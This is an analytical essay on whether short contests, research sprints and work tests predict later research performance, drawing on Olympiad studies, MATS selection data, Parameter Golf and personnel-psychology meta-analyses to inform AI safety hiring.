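Paudel and Sheshappanavar found the same problem when measuring which techniques worked. They first compared the average scores of submissions with and without each technique. Many techniques looked valuable, partly because people adopted them late, on top of everything others had already discovered. When they compared only the 429 strongest submissions with one another, most of these advantages shrank to almost nothing. The clearest exception was combining the language model with a 1980s method that predicts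 text by counting short sequences. Only 28 submissions used the most effective version of this combination.

The idea that helped most among strong entries was one that few people tried, which gives some support to Chen's emphasis on creativity. But two researchers had to use a statistical analysis to identify it. OpenAI picked out some of the notable ideas by hand. *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the company's report after the contest, highlights nine record-setting submissions and explains each one. One combined earlier entrants' improvements particularly well, and another added new components from scratch. OpenAI also kept a separate track for unusual approaches that did not set records. It judged these mainly on technical interest, and its three favourites were not necessarily the three best scorers.

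Public, dated submissions let an employer see who introduced an idea and who copied it, which is much harder with a team's sprint report. Credit is still imperfect, because most submitters mentioned using AI coding agents, which OpenAI says made attribution more difficult.

Some entrants also left evidence of how they work. One, who posts as tims-ml and taught himself AI without a computer science degree, valued the contest for judging what people could do instead of their CVs. He and a partner published an account that links each of their hypotheses, including the ones that failed, to the experiment that tested it. An employer looking for a careful researcher would learn more from it than from the pair's place on the leaderboard.

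OpenAI concluded that the challenge had become "a meaningful talent discovery surface", and that open-ended challenges can reveal exceptional persistence and taste in machine learning, where taste means good judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Six weeks is long enough to show more persistence than a weekend can, but it also favours people with free evenings. The report does not include the number of people OpenAI interviewed or hired, and it is too early to know how they will perform. OpenAI does seem to take its own contests seriously as a signal, since its job advertisement for early-career researchers, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, lists top performers in an OpenAI challenge alongside mathematics and programming champions as the kind of people it wants.

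### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety organisations can safely copy Facebook and OpenAI in treating a strong result as a reason to look more closely at someone. Facebook read the code before offering interviews, and OpenAI refused to commit to following its own rankings. This takes little effort, because an employer only has to read the work of a few dozen people. As with Apart's later stages, an employer who looks more closely will find people whom the first ranking overrated but not those it underrated.

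The companies' apparent success is harder to transfer to AI safety. Someone who wins a sales forecasting contest has already done part of the job Walmart was offering. Data science jobs include many such problems, where someone else has chosen the question and there is a correct answer to check against. AI safety researchers often have to decide what is worth measuring before there is anything to score. Research sprints test this skill a little, and Kaggle contests almost not at all.

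Automatic scoring would be attractive to sprint organisers because judges seem to agree little about novelty, and it fits some safety work. For example, an organisation could train a hidden flaw into each of several language models, give everyone the same models, and score entrants on how many flaws they found. This would fairly test skill at finding flaws, which some safety teams need, but not whether someone can come up with a research agenda. It therefore suits an employer filling a specific post better than a fellowship looking for future research leaders.

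A contest with a single score also gives entrants more reason to look for errors that lower their scores than for errors that raise them. Late in Parameter Golf, entrants found a mistake in how they handled the start of documents when testing their models, which had been making their scores look worse. Paudel and Sheshappanavar, meanwhile, excluded 48 submissions with implausibly good scores because they suspected that the models had seen the test data. In safety research, errors that make results look better are often the more harmful kind, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. A sprint could reward people for finding flaws in their own or another team's results, and judges who score rigour already do some of this.

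The measures vendors favour, such as time to hire, matter less in AI safety. Recruitment agencies pay for hackathons because they have posts to fill and too few good applicants. MATS, by contrast, had about 18 applicants for every offer in its summer 2026 round. An organisation with that many applicants gains little from filling a post in 20 days instead of 60, and much more from choosing the right person among hundreds.

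OpenAI could eventually learn whether its Parameter Golf contest works by comparing the later performance of people it noticed through the contest with that of people who joined in the same year by other routes. Its managers would have to rate both groups without knowing how each person was recruited. With few hires, chance could easily hide a real difference or create a false one. Most AI safety organisations are far smaller than OpenAI and may hire one or two people a year through a sprint, so they would have to pool their records to learn anything within a few years.

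## Whether results in short contests predict later performance

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows all the entrants to an AI safety sprint, winners and non-winners alike, into their later research. Organisers publish success stories, which cover early outcomes for a few people. *Hacking away at p(doom)*, the organisers' account of one AI safety hackathon, mentions a winner who was about to start a work trial at Workshop Labs and two people who applied to the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First straight after the event. Evidence about whether sprint results predict later performance therefore has to be indirect, drawn from other contests and tests whose entrants were followed.

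### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The best evidence that results in a short contest can predict later research comes from mathematics. Each year, countries send up to six secondary-school students each to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they work alone on six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) tracked all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, including those who won nothing, using a volunteer-run list of mathematics doctorates and a database of mathematical publications. People who left mathematics counted as having no doctorate and no papers.

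About 22 per cent of the students later earned a doctorate in mathematics. Among students from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of about 11, so a student one standard deviation above average was about 11 percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate. That is a correlation of roughly 0.27, which is modest for predicting one person's outcome but large enough to help in choosing among thousands.

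Olympiad points on the harder problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. An Olympiad has a tight time limit, but most entrants can't solve the hard problems at all, so this is some evidence that tests limited by difficulty are more useful for finding researchers than tests limited by time. A sprint organiser could apply this by giving more credit for one hard thing done well than for several easy ones.

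The differences were greatest at the top. A gold medallist who went on to a mathematics doctorate was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best departments. This figure is based on very few people, since only about nine of the students, or roughly 0.2 per cent, won a Fields Medal.

A medal might also help people's careers directly, so that the contest partly causes the careers it seems to predict. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing students who narrowly won a given medal with those who narrowly missed it, and found that the higher medal did not make a doctorate any more likely. So the scores seem to reflect something about the students themselves, though it could be practice or interest as much as talent.

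Students from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than students from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, but their entrants may also have trained harder for the contest or cared less about mathematics for its own sake. If similar gaps exist in AI safety, a good sprint result from Bogotá or Cape Town would predict less research than the same result from London, even if the judges had measured ability perfectly. Follow-up studies of worldwide sprints should therefore compare entrants within each region first.

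### The same kind of contest in other subjects

Four other subjects have similar Olympiads, and they don't all predict later performance equally well. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) matched 37,244 Olympiad participants against the winners of 126 major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 undergraduates from Caltech, the most successful of the ten leading universities compared.

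Medallists in informatics, the Olympiad closest to a programming contest, won prizes at about ten times the rate of graduates of those ten universities. Physics medals were only weakly linked to prizes. Chemistry participants had won one prize and biology participants none.

Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the weaker prize results for biology and chemistry contests can be explained by research in those fields depending more on equipment, colleagues and luck. They point out that mathematics participants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than informatics or physics participants won in any field. They suggest that mathematics problems may test a more general ability, or that mathematics contests may attract more people and so find stronger ones. Prizes are also rare and slow to arrive, and the chemistry and biology contests look better when measured by doctorates. Of the 100 highest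 scorers in each subject in 2000, 66 per cent in chemistry and 48 per cent in biology later earned a doctorate, compared with 65 per cent in mathematics.

A contest can predict who will stay in a field without predicting who will do outstanding work there. An organisation that counts former sprint entrants with AI safety jobs is measuring who stays.

The Olympiad also differs from a sprint in ways that should make it predict better. Students compete alone on the same problems, which have known solutions, so marking them depends far less on taste than marking novelty does. Most of the students have also come through regional and national rounds, whereas a sprint entrant may be attempting research for the first time. On the other hand, Olympiad problems resemble a mathematician's work much less than a sprint report resembles an AI safety researcher's. Students can't consult the literature,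 work with others or choose the question. Olympiad results predict research performance anyway, so a test can be useful without resembling the job.

### Weekly AI contests in Thailand

*Structured Hackathons* (Puthipiroj, Supnithi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training programme in Thailand that used contests more like hackathons. A series of 36-hour online contests on six consecutive weekends drew 513 entrants. Those who did reasonably well could take a technical test and an interview, and 175 got places on a two-month programme. Participants competed in a new Kaggle contest each week, usually in teams, and took a 100-question multiple-choice exam on machine learning before and after the programme.

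Puthipiroj and colleagues put the contest results into a statistical model, which explained 22 per cent of the variation in final exam scores. That is a correlation of about 0.47 between predicted and actual scores, which sounds encouraging. They tested the model on students whose data had not been used to train it, so the result is less likely to reflect chance patterns in the training data.

But the model did not use only contest results. Its 117 inputs included two practice exams and 71 background variables such as age. The practice exams accounted for 21 per cent of the importance of the ten most useful inputs, which is unsurprising because practice exams should predict an exam. The most useful input was the team's score in the third contest, when teams had 13 to 15 members. The 175 students therefore had only about a dozen different team scores, which might reflect who happened to be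 on which team.

The exam is also a weak measure of later performance, since students took it at the end of the same programme and it covered material they had just studied. The result is mild evidence that people who do well in contests know more machine learning, but it is not evidence about their research ability.

The six weekend contests that helped to choose the students were much closer to sprints. But only admitted students sat the final exam, so its results can't show whether those contests picked the right people.

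### The MATS coding test

The most direct evidence from within AI safety comes from MATS records. In three cohorts before the summer of 2026, applicants took the same timed coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and mentors' ratings.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Rated fellows with a score | Correlation with ratings |
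|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

People with higher scores were clearly more likely to get in. This is weak evidence that the test is useful, since the selectors probably looked at the scores and MATS counted the score of anyone recorded as cheating as zero. Among the fellows, people who had done well on the test got no better ratings than people who had done badly (last column).

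With about 60 or 70 fellows in a cohort, a single correlation could easily be off by 0.2. Combining the three cohorts gives an average correlation of about −0.09, with an uncertainty range of roughly −0.23 to 0.06. These figures leave out the quarter to a third of rated fellows in each cohort who had no test score.

Other parts of the application predicted mentors' ratings only slightly better than the coding test did. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application features together explain 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. These features include the coding score, education and, in the last two cohorts, reviewers' scores for things like research independence and publication record.

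Even these percentages are too high. The first cohort had only 57 fellows and about five features. Five columns of random numbers would explain about 9 per cent of the variation in a group that size, so the cohort's 8 per cent is no better than chance. The later cohorts had about nine features, and the usual correction for the number of features reduces their figures to roughly 23 and 12 per cent. MATS concludes that it can hope to spot applicants who are likely to struggle, but that ranking the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork".

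### Contest winners at Google

The best-known claim against contests comes from Peter Norvig, an AI researcher at Google. He said in a talk that Google had used machine learning to study its own hiring and found that winning programming contests was a negative factor for job performance. He suggested that contest winners get used to producing a solution fast and moving on, while people do better at the job if they reflect and make sure things are right.

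This claim is very close to the sceptics' worry about sprints, and people have repeated it for years, but Norvig has since withdrawn it. He explained that the correlation appeared in the first, small set of data but went away when Google gathered more. He added that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some spurious correlations and can make up a story about them.

The original analysis had other problems. Bartholomew Furrow (2017), in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, points out that it recorded only whether a person had taken part in a contest, so the winner of a major international contest got the same label as someone who had lost an easy regional one. The model also used many overlapping features, which can make the score of any one feature misleading. Furrow had once worked on a system that predicted clicks on advertisements. It counted a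 user and an advertiser both being in Germany against a click, probably because another feature had already given credit for a German word in the advertisement.

Furrow used to lead the engineering of Code Jam, Google's programming contest, so he has a stake in the matter. Norvig's retraction makes Furrow's case much easier to accept. But Furrow's main objection was that Google had studied only the people it hired, and that objection applies to the MATS result too.

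### How selection can hide a real link

Checking a score only among people already selected distorts its correlation with later performance, an effect called range restriction. In the simplest case, everyone admitted has a high score, so the scores barely differ and correlate more weakly with later performance. Suppose a test correlates 0.30 with later performance among all applicants, scores follow a bell curve, and a programme admits the top 8 per cent on that test alone. Among those admitted, the correlation falls to about 0.12.

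The effect is worse when selectors combine the test with something else, because applicants who do poorly on one must then do well on the other to be selected. This is called Berkson's paradox. A short post prompted by Norvig's remark, *Berkson's paradox* (2015), describes a hypothetical university that marks applicants from 0 to 100 on both contests and jobs, and accepts anyone with a total of 150 or more. An applicant with 100 for contests needs only 50 for jobs, but one with 50 for contests needs 100. If every combination of marks is equally common among applicants, the two marks are uncorrelated among all applicants but have a correlation of −0.5 among those accepted.

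The same thing happens with more realistic numbers. Suppose that a fellowship gives each applicant a coding test and an interview, and that the two scores are independent and follow bell curves. It admits the top 8 per cent on the sum of the scores, which is about the share of test-takers that MATS admitted in cohort 8.0. An applicant with an average score on one needs a score in about the top 2 per cent on the other to get in. Among the people admitted, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.73.

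Suppose that among all applicants, the coding test correlates 0.30 with later performance and the interview correlates 0.41. All scores are in standard deviations, which measure how far people typically differ from the average.

1. Among those admitted, a fellow who scored one unit higher on the coding test should perform 0.30 units better because of it.
2. That fellow also scored 0.73 units lower in the interview, on average, because of the trade-off.
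3. The lower interview score goes with performance that is 0.73 × 0.41 = 0.30 units worse.
4. The two effects cancel out, so the coding test has no correlation with performance among the fellows.

The interview's correlation also falls, from 0.41 to about 0.16. An analyst with only the fellows' records would probably conclude that the test was useless and the interview nearly useless.

Dropping the coding test would be a mistake. On these assumptions, the fellows perform 0.93 units better than the average applicant, but the top 8 per cent chosen on the interview alone would perform only 0.76 units better. The test's benefit is visible only when the fellows are compared with the people it kept out.

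### What remains of the MATS and Google findings

*Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS's comparison with a take-home task, mentions "severe range restriction". However, MATS's analysis of the coding test calls the lack of correlation with ratings "a robust finding". It is unclear whether range restriction is strong enough to explain that finding too.

It probably isn't, at least if the test is as good as the one in the invented example. The coding score counted for half of the decision in that example, which would give it an AUC of about 0.88 for predicting admission. MATS's AUCs were 0.70 to 0.78, so its coding scores had much less influence on who got in, and selection should have distorted them less. We can work out how much less by adjusting the example to match each cohort's admission rate and AUC, while still assuming that everything else in the selection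 correlates 0.41 with ratings.

| Cohort | Expected correlation among fellows if the true figure is 0.30 | Expected if the true figure is 0.15 | What MATS found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.02 |

If the coding test had a correlation of 0.30 with ratings among all applicants, the average over the three cohorts should have been about 0.15. MATS found an average of −0.09, and 0.15 is well outside the uncertainty range. A true correlation of either 0.15 or zero would produce an average close to zero, which fits the data fairly well.

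Range restriction could completely hide a true correlation of 0.30 in cohort 8.0 only if the other selection criteria together correlated about 0.95 with mentors' ratings. No selection method comes close to that, and MATS's figures for its application features are far lower. In cohort 9.0, where coding scores mattered more for admission, a correlation of 0.62 would be enough, which is less implausible but still high.

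These estimates assume that the data follow bell curves and that the people who took the test were a fair sample of applicants. Between 57 and 71 per cent of those who completed an application had a score. If MATS screened out weaker applicants before the test, the link among everyone who applied could be stronger than the table suggests.

The details of the ratings suggest that selection did have some effect. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, meaning how far a fellow shares the programme's aims. Coding scores had almost no correlation with research execution (−0.04 to −0.09), but they correlated negatively with mission alignment (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Being good at coding seems unlikely to make someone care less about AI safety, but selection could produce this pattern, because an applicant with a poor coding score probably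 got in through an unusually strong commitment to the field or deep knowledge of it.

So the coding test is a poor predictor of which admitted fellows will do better. It doesn't follow that the test is unrelated to research ability among all applicants, though any relation is probably weak. MATS's recommendation to rely on the test less still holds, because a weak test adds little. If the true correlation is 0.15, dropping the test in cohort 8.0 would have lowered the fellows' average rating by only about 0.05 units. A coding test might still be useful for other purposes, such as ruling out people who can't program at all.

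Norvig has withdrawn the negative correlation from the Google finding, and even if it had held up, it would not have meant that contest winners make worse engineers. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively* (2015) points out that the claim can't be true of the general population, since most people can't code. Contest results could predict better performance among applicants and still correlate negatively with performance among those hired, if the company had relied on them too much. In the example above, a test that correlates 0.20 with performance among all applicants would have a correlation of about −0.08 among those admitted.

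According to Furrow, Google relied on contests too much in the early 2000s. He got an internship there after one phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam. He compares this way of hiring to a basketball team that picks half its players from a list of the country's highest jumpers. He says the best jumpers on that team will be its worst players, even though jumping is useful in basketball.

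Norvig's explanation, that contests teach people to work fast and move on, could still be true. But nothing in the Google data supports it, and the informatics medallists' record of scientific prizes is some evidence against it.

Apart could easily run into the same problem, because it chooses fellows on their work in the Studio as well as their sprint reports. A team with a mediocre sprint report will reach the fellowship only if it does something impressive afterwards, so among Apart's fellows the sprint score may be unrelated to later success, even if the sprint is a decent test. Apart could check by inviting a few randomly chosen teams from below the usual cut-off and seeing how they do.

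### Mentors' ratings as a yardstick

The MATS result also depends on mentors' ratings being a good measure of research performance. MATS has studied these ratings, which have some obvious weaknesses.

In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation across the four dimensions, depending on the cohort. If the four were unrelated, the largest factor would account for about 25 per cent. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow affects every rating. But people who are good at one part of research are often good at the others too, which could also explain the result, and the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. MATS could find out by having different people rate different dimensions.

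The ratings are also bunched together. The average is between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort, and a quarter to a third of fellows get 8 or more. If most mentors give most fellows a 7 or an 8, it would be hard to predict who gets which, even with a very good test.

Comparing mentors' ratings with another measure does not help much. Reviewers score the research plans that fellows write during the programme. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these scores had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, and practically none with the number of papers fellows later published. MATS suggests that its newest marking scheme may be measuring something mentors don't care about, such as how far a plan would reduce the risks from AI, but the correlations could also be low because both measures are noisy.

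This also casts doubt on how well sprint results predict later performance. Research plans, much like sprint reports, are short documents that reviewers mark against set criteria, and fellows write them after months of mentoring. If reviewers' marks for these plans hardly predict what fellows go on to publish, judges' marks for a weekend report are unlikely to predict later publications much better.

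Noisy ratings would also make the coding test look less predictive than it is. MATS does not report how closely two mentors would agree about the same fellow. Assuming the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a test that correlated 0.15 with them would correlate about 0.21 with the fellows' real performance, which is still weak.

MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record did predict both mentors' ratings and publications after the programme with some consistency. The models that used application features to predict later publications had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but MATS tested them on the same people it had used to build them, which makes them look more accurate than they are.

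A publication record takes years to build, so it reflects typical performance much more than a timed test does. But most newcomers, the people sprint organisers hope to find, do not have one.

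## How work tests select researchers, and how well

Most newcomers have no publication record, so employers have to give them a task to see how they work. A work test is more controlled than a sprint because every applicant does the same task alone.

### How to build a work test

Psychologists usually call work tests "work samples". Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, define one as a test in which applicants perform actual tasks that are physically or psychologically similar to those of the job. The procedure is the same for everyone, and experts in the occupation help design the scoring. They excluded tests that only ask people what they would do in a situation, and written tests of job knowledge.

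In a hypothetical example, a safety team that spends much of its time checking claims about language models could choose an old draft paper with known mistakes. Every applicant would get the same draft and data, and three hours to say which conclusions hold up and plan the next experiment. Before reading any answers, two researchers would write a rubric, with perhaps three points for noticing that one result rests on five examples and up to four for an experiment that could prove the main claim wrong. A colleague would replace applicants' names with numbers, and the two researchers would mark every answer separately.

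The answers are anonymous, so the graders cannot favour someone from a famous laboratory. But to write the rubric, they have to know what a good answer looks like, which is hard when the job is new.

### Why the estimate for work samples fell

For decades, work samples had the best record of any selection method. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) reported a validity of 0.54 for them. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) repeated that figure in a summary of 85 years of research, where it was the highest of the 19 methods compared. Combining a work sample with an intelligence test raised the validity to 0.63.

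The current estimate of the validity of work tests is 0.33. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 61 of every 100 people in the better half on the test are also in the better half at work. At a validity of 0.54, it would be about 68.

The old figure goes back to the 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino, written before psychologists had statistical methods for pooling studies. Roth and colleagues found several reasons to distrust it. Asher and Sciarrino had counted some written tests of job knowledge as work samples. For six of the correlations, which averaged 0.69, the people who rated the workers' performance had also given them the test or knew their scores. Some researchers had also compared only the top and bottom thirds of workers, which exaggerates the correlation. For example, leaving out workers who scored in the middle third on the test would raise a true correlation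 of 0.33 to about 0.39.

Without such studies, the average correlation was 0.26. Roth and colleagues got 0.33 after adjusting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. Studies published after 1982 had slightly lower correlations than earlier ones, 0.25 compared with 0.31.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, adopted the figure of 0.33 for work samples. They mainly argue that psychologists had corrected too much for range restriction and so overrated many selection methods. This explains most of the fall in the estimate for intelligence tests but none of the fall for work samples. Schmidt and Hunter lacked the data to make that correction for work samples, and Sackett and colleagues did not make it either.

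| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Intelligence test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Work experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Work samples are still among the better methods, and Sackett and colleagues point out that the strongest methods are all specific to the job. The low figure for experience, which covers only what people had done before they were hired, supports Apart's preference for project work over credentials. However, a sprint report is a much less standardised work sample than the tests in these studies.

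An employer can still gain a lot from a validity of 0.33. Schmidt and Hunter estimate the gain per hire by multiplying the test's validity, how much output varies between people, and how far above average the hires scored. They put the standard deviation of output in managerial and professional jobs at 48 per cent of the average. If an employer hires the top tenth on a test, the hires' scores will be about 1.75 standard deviations above average. With a validity of 0.54, they would produce about 45 per cent more than people chosen at random, and with 0.33 about 28 per cent more. These numbers are only rough, because research output is hard to measure in percentages.

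The bigger problem for AI safety organisations is that 53 of the 54 studies tested people who already had the job. Those studies show that people who are good at a job now also do well on a sample of it now. Someone who has done the work for a year has had time to learn what the test covers, and an applicant may not have. Schmidt and Hunter also warned that work samples suit only people who already know the job. Roth and colleagues found no clear trend with job complexity, on a scale from unskilled work to scientists, so there is no particular reason to expect a much higher or lower figure for researchers.

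### The MATS research-judgement test

In its summer 2026 round, MATS tested whether applicants to its empirical track could tell a good research direction from a bad one, which sprints measure poorly. Applicants read an invented scenario about nanobots and assessed the research direction proposed in it. The exercise is a borderline work test under Roth and colleagues' definition, because researchers judge proposals as part of their job, but not made-up ones about nanobots.

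MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.634 (uncertainty range 0.570 to 0.694) for predicting whether at least one stream ranked an applicant, based on 393 test takers. Streams ranked 47 per cent of the 55 people whose answers exceeded expectations, 28 per cent of those who met expectations, 21 per cent of those who came near and 12 per cent of those who fell below. These groups exclude 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools. Only 26 of the 100 ranked applicants in these groups had the top grade, so a programme that selected only people with that grade would have missed about three-quarters of the applicants its mentors wanted.

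These figures show whom the mentors chose, not who did well afterwards. The mentors seem to have seen the scores, since MATS says that streams disregarded the high scores of applicants it had flagged for misusing AI. If mentors used the scores when ranking people, the AUC partly measures how much they trusted the test, and it could be high even if the test were useless.

The test was also optional in some streams. Of the 791 applicants at this stage, 398 did not take it. They had lower application scores on average, and streams ranked 11 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent of those who took it. MATS thinks that letting applicants skip the test makes it look better than it is, and suggests making it compulsory. But it could also make the test look worse, because the AUC compares takers only with other takers.

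The research-judgement test seems to measure something that the rest of the application misses. Its scores had a correlation of just 0.03 with the combined application score, which predicted rankings among the same people about as well as the test did (AUC 0.624). MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that using both raised the AUC to 0.669, though the uncertainty range for this gain just includes zero. The coding test added only about 0.01 to the AUC in a larger group.

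A work test could be unrelated to the application score because it measures something new or because it measures mostly noise. The best evidence against noise is in MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, where the two parts of the test correlate at 0.64. If we treat the parts like two judges, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the whole test a reliability of 0.78. That may be too high, because both parts use the same scenario, and an applicant who misunderstood it would do badly on both. MATS suggests dropping the second part to save applicants' time, since the first predicted rankings just as well alone, but by the same calculation this would lower the reliability to 0.64.

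MATS also gave a writing test to 82 applicants, most of them applying for policy and governance work. It concludes that the applicants whom streams ranked scored visibly higher, but in its own figures the ranked and unranked applicants had the same mean score (3.2) and the same median (3.5). Only 16 of the 82 were ranked, so the test might still have some value that a sample this small can't show.

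Once mentors have rated the summer fellows, MATS will have both a rating and a research-judgement score for perhaps 70 of them, if people who took the test got offers at the same rate as other ranked applicants. A correlation based on 70 people could easily be off by 0.24 in either direction, which is precise enough to identify a very good test but not to tell a modestly useful one from a useless one.

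### Anthropic and OpenAI's engineering task

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran Megastream, one of the summer streams. They considered all of the roughly 600 applicants at the third stage and sent about 80 to 112 of them a five-hour research-engineering task. The task was designed independently of MATS's rubric, so comparing the two is a check on both. Among the 87 people who finished the task, task scores and rubric scores had almost no correlation (0.05).

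MATS also compared scores on the task with marks for each part of the application. Marks for software engineering and for the coding test each had a correlation of about 0.15 with task scores, which is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. People with higher marks for mathematics scored slightly lower on the task, which could be another case of Berkson's paradox.

Megastream seems to have weighed the task heavily. The six people who received offers averaged 31.8 points, compared with 22.2 for the 80 it rejected after the task. Yet 29 per cent of those 80 were ranked by at least one stream, so other mentors probably wanted some of them.

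The application score and the task could both be useful despite the near-zero correlation between them. All 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, which makes any link between the two look weaker. Language models produced the application score by reading about people's past work, while the task measures what people can build in an afternoon. People could differ a lot on these and still make equally good researchers. To find out which is more useful, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to compare both with how well the people they chose did later, but they chose only six, which is far too few for that comparison.

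### Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round

An employer can learn much more about its work tests if it watches some applicants work for months before making a final decision. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, did this when hiring research analysts in 2018. The job was to investigate questions such as how well its past grants had worked. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a process with a CV screen, three paid remote work tests, an interview and a three-month trial. Staff graded the tests without knowing whose they were.

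Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of the 12, and it hired one other applicant without a trial because their work tests were outstanding.

Even after the tests and an interview, Open Philanthropy usually did not have a good idea of who would fit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that it could get one much sooner than four to six weeks in. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to choose researchers on a few hours' work. But much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so it had no finished examples to show people and could not easily define good performance. A team hiring someone to run a familiar type of experiment should find it easier to judge who fits.

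Open Philanthropy did not hire eight people after the trial, but this doesn't necessarily mean it was a mistake to select them using the work tests. Muehlhauser thought the main limit was the organisation's ability to train and use people, and he suspected that several candidates it turned down could excel there in future. He doesn't say how test scores compared with performance in the trial.

Open Philanthropy also found that a realistic test is not always fair. It borrowed some tests from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over years and knew what a good answer looked like. These seemed fair and reliable but were less relevant to the job. Open Philanthropy also wrote its own test, which imitated evaluating a possible grant. This test was somewhat informative about fit but may have given too much credit to people who already knew particular ideas. Work tests can therefore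 favor people with prior knowledge, just as sprints favor people who already know the tools. Muehlhauser expected to need several rounds of trials before he was happy with the tests.

### Neel Nanda's application task

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He also supervises MATS fellows and chooses them through his own process, which is part work test and part sprint.

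Nanda describes the 2025 version in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then sent him a report on what they had learned. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary. The best 32 or so joined a paid five-week online programme, with three weeks of part-time preparation followed by a two-week full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda then chose about eight people, largely based on their sprint projects, for a 12-week research phase in which they would write a paper with him.

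The first task resembles a sprint because applicants find a question and produce a small piece of research in a short time. But they work alone, one supervisor's standards apply to everyone, and they can learn as much as they like before they start counting hours. Beginners who need ten hours to set up the software can do that beforehand, but only if they have the free time.

The two-week sprint in the second stage is also much longer than a weekend, and everyone has had three weeks to prepare. With the invented numbers used earlier, a ten-hour handicap would take up an eighth of an 80-hour sprint instead of most of a 16-hour one. Because participants work in pairs, it is again hard to tell who did what, though Nanda can see more of the work than judges who only read a report. His stream had already used a sprint to help decide admission in winter 2023–24, and *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026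 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice circulated by DMANET, shows that he kept the five-week phase for about 32 people in the summer 2026 round.

Nanda says the task lets him find the best applicants, not just those who look good on paper. He calls it a fairly realistic simulation of research, though he says his assessments are "still super noisy". His best evidence is that five of the eight fellows in one cohort were doing extremely well despite having had very little experience of interpretability. All his recent fellows had also published a paper at a top machine learning conference as joint first authors.

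This is good evidence that the process can find people whom a CV screen would miss. It is weaker evidence that it finds the best ones, because the fellows had 12 weeks of Nanda's supervision, often followed by an extension. Eight to ten people from the same cohort who did not get past the exploration phase also wrote papers based on their sprint projects with Nanda's help, and five found other mentors at MATS. Some of the people he turned down were clearly capable of research, as we should expect with about four good candidates for every place.

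Nanda is in an unusually good position to test how well a short task predicts a longer one. He could compare the 32 people's scores on the first task with the quality of their sprint projects, and after a few rounds he would have data on more than 100 people. Occasionally admitting a few applicants from just below the cut-off would help, because admitting only high scorers would make the link look weaker than it is.

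### Objections to work tests

The most common complaint about work tests is the time they take. Every 100 people who apply to Nanda together spend at least 1,200 hours on the task, or 30 weeks of full-time work, and most of them are not accepted. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant reports tracking 31 hours on the whole process, including nine interviews in one week, though he thought most people spent less. People with children or a second job have more trouble finding this time, so a demanding test may partly select for free time, as sprints do.

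Employers can pay applicants for work tests, as Open Philanthropy did. Fewer than 1 per cent of its applicants explicitly withdrew, which Muehlhauser took as a sign that the process had put off fewer good candidates than he had feared. But that figure excludes people who read the advertisement and never applied, and those who stopped replying. Employers can also start with a short stage. MATS (2026) cut the first stage of its summer application to one or two hours for most people, so only those who get further face long tests.

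Nanda says he designed the task to be worth doing whether or not the applicant is accepted. Some unsuccessful applicants told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue a research career. That is plausible, but people who felt they had wasted a week of evenings are less likely to write to him. He advises people not to apply if the task doesn't sound fun to them.

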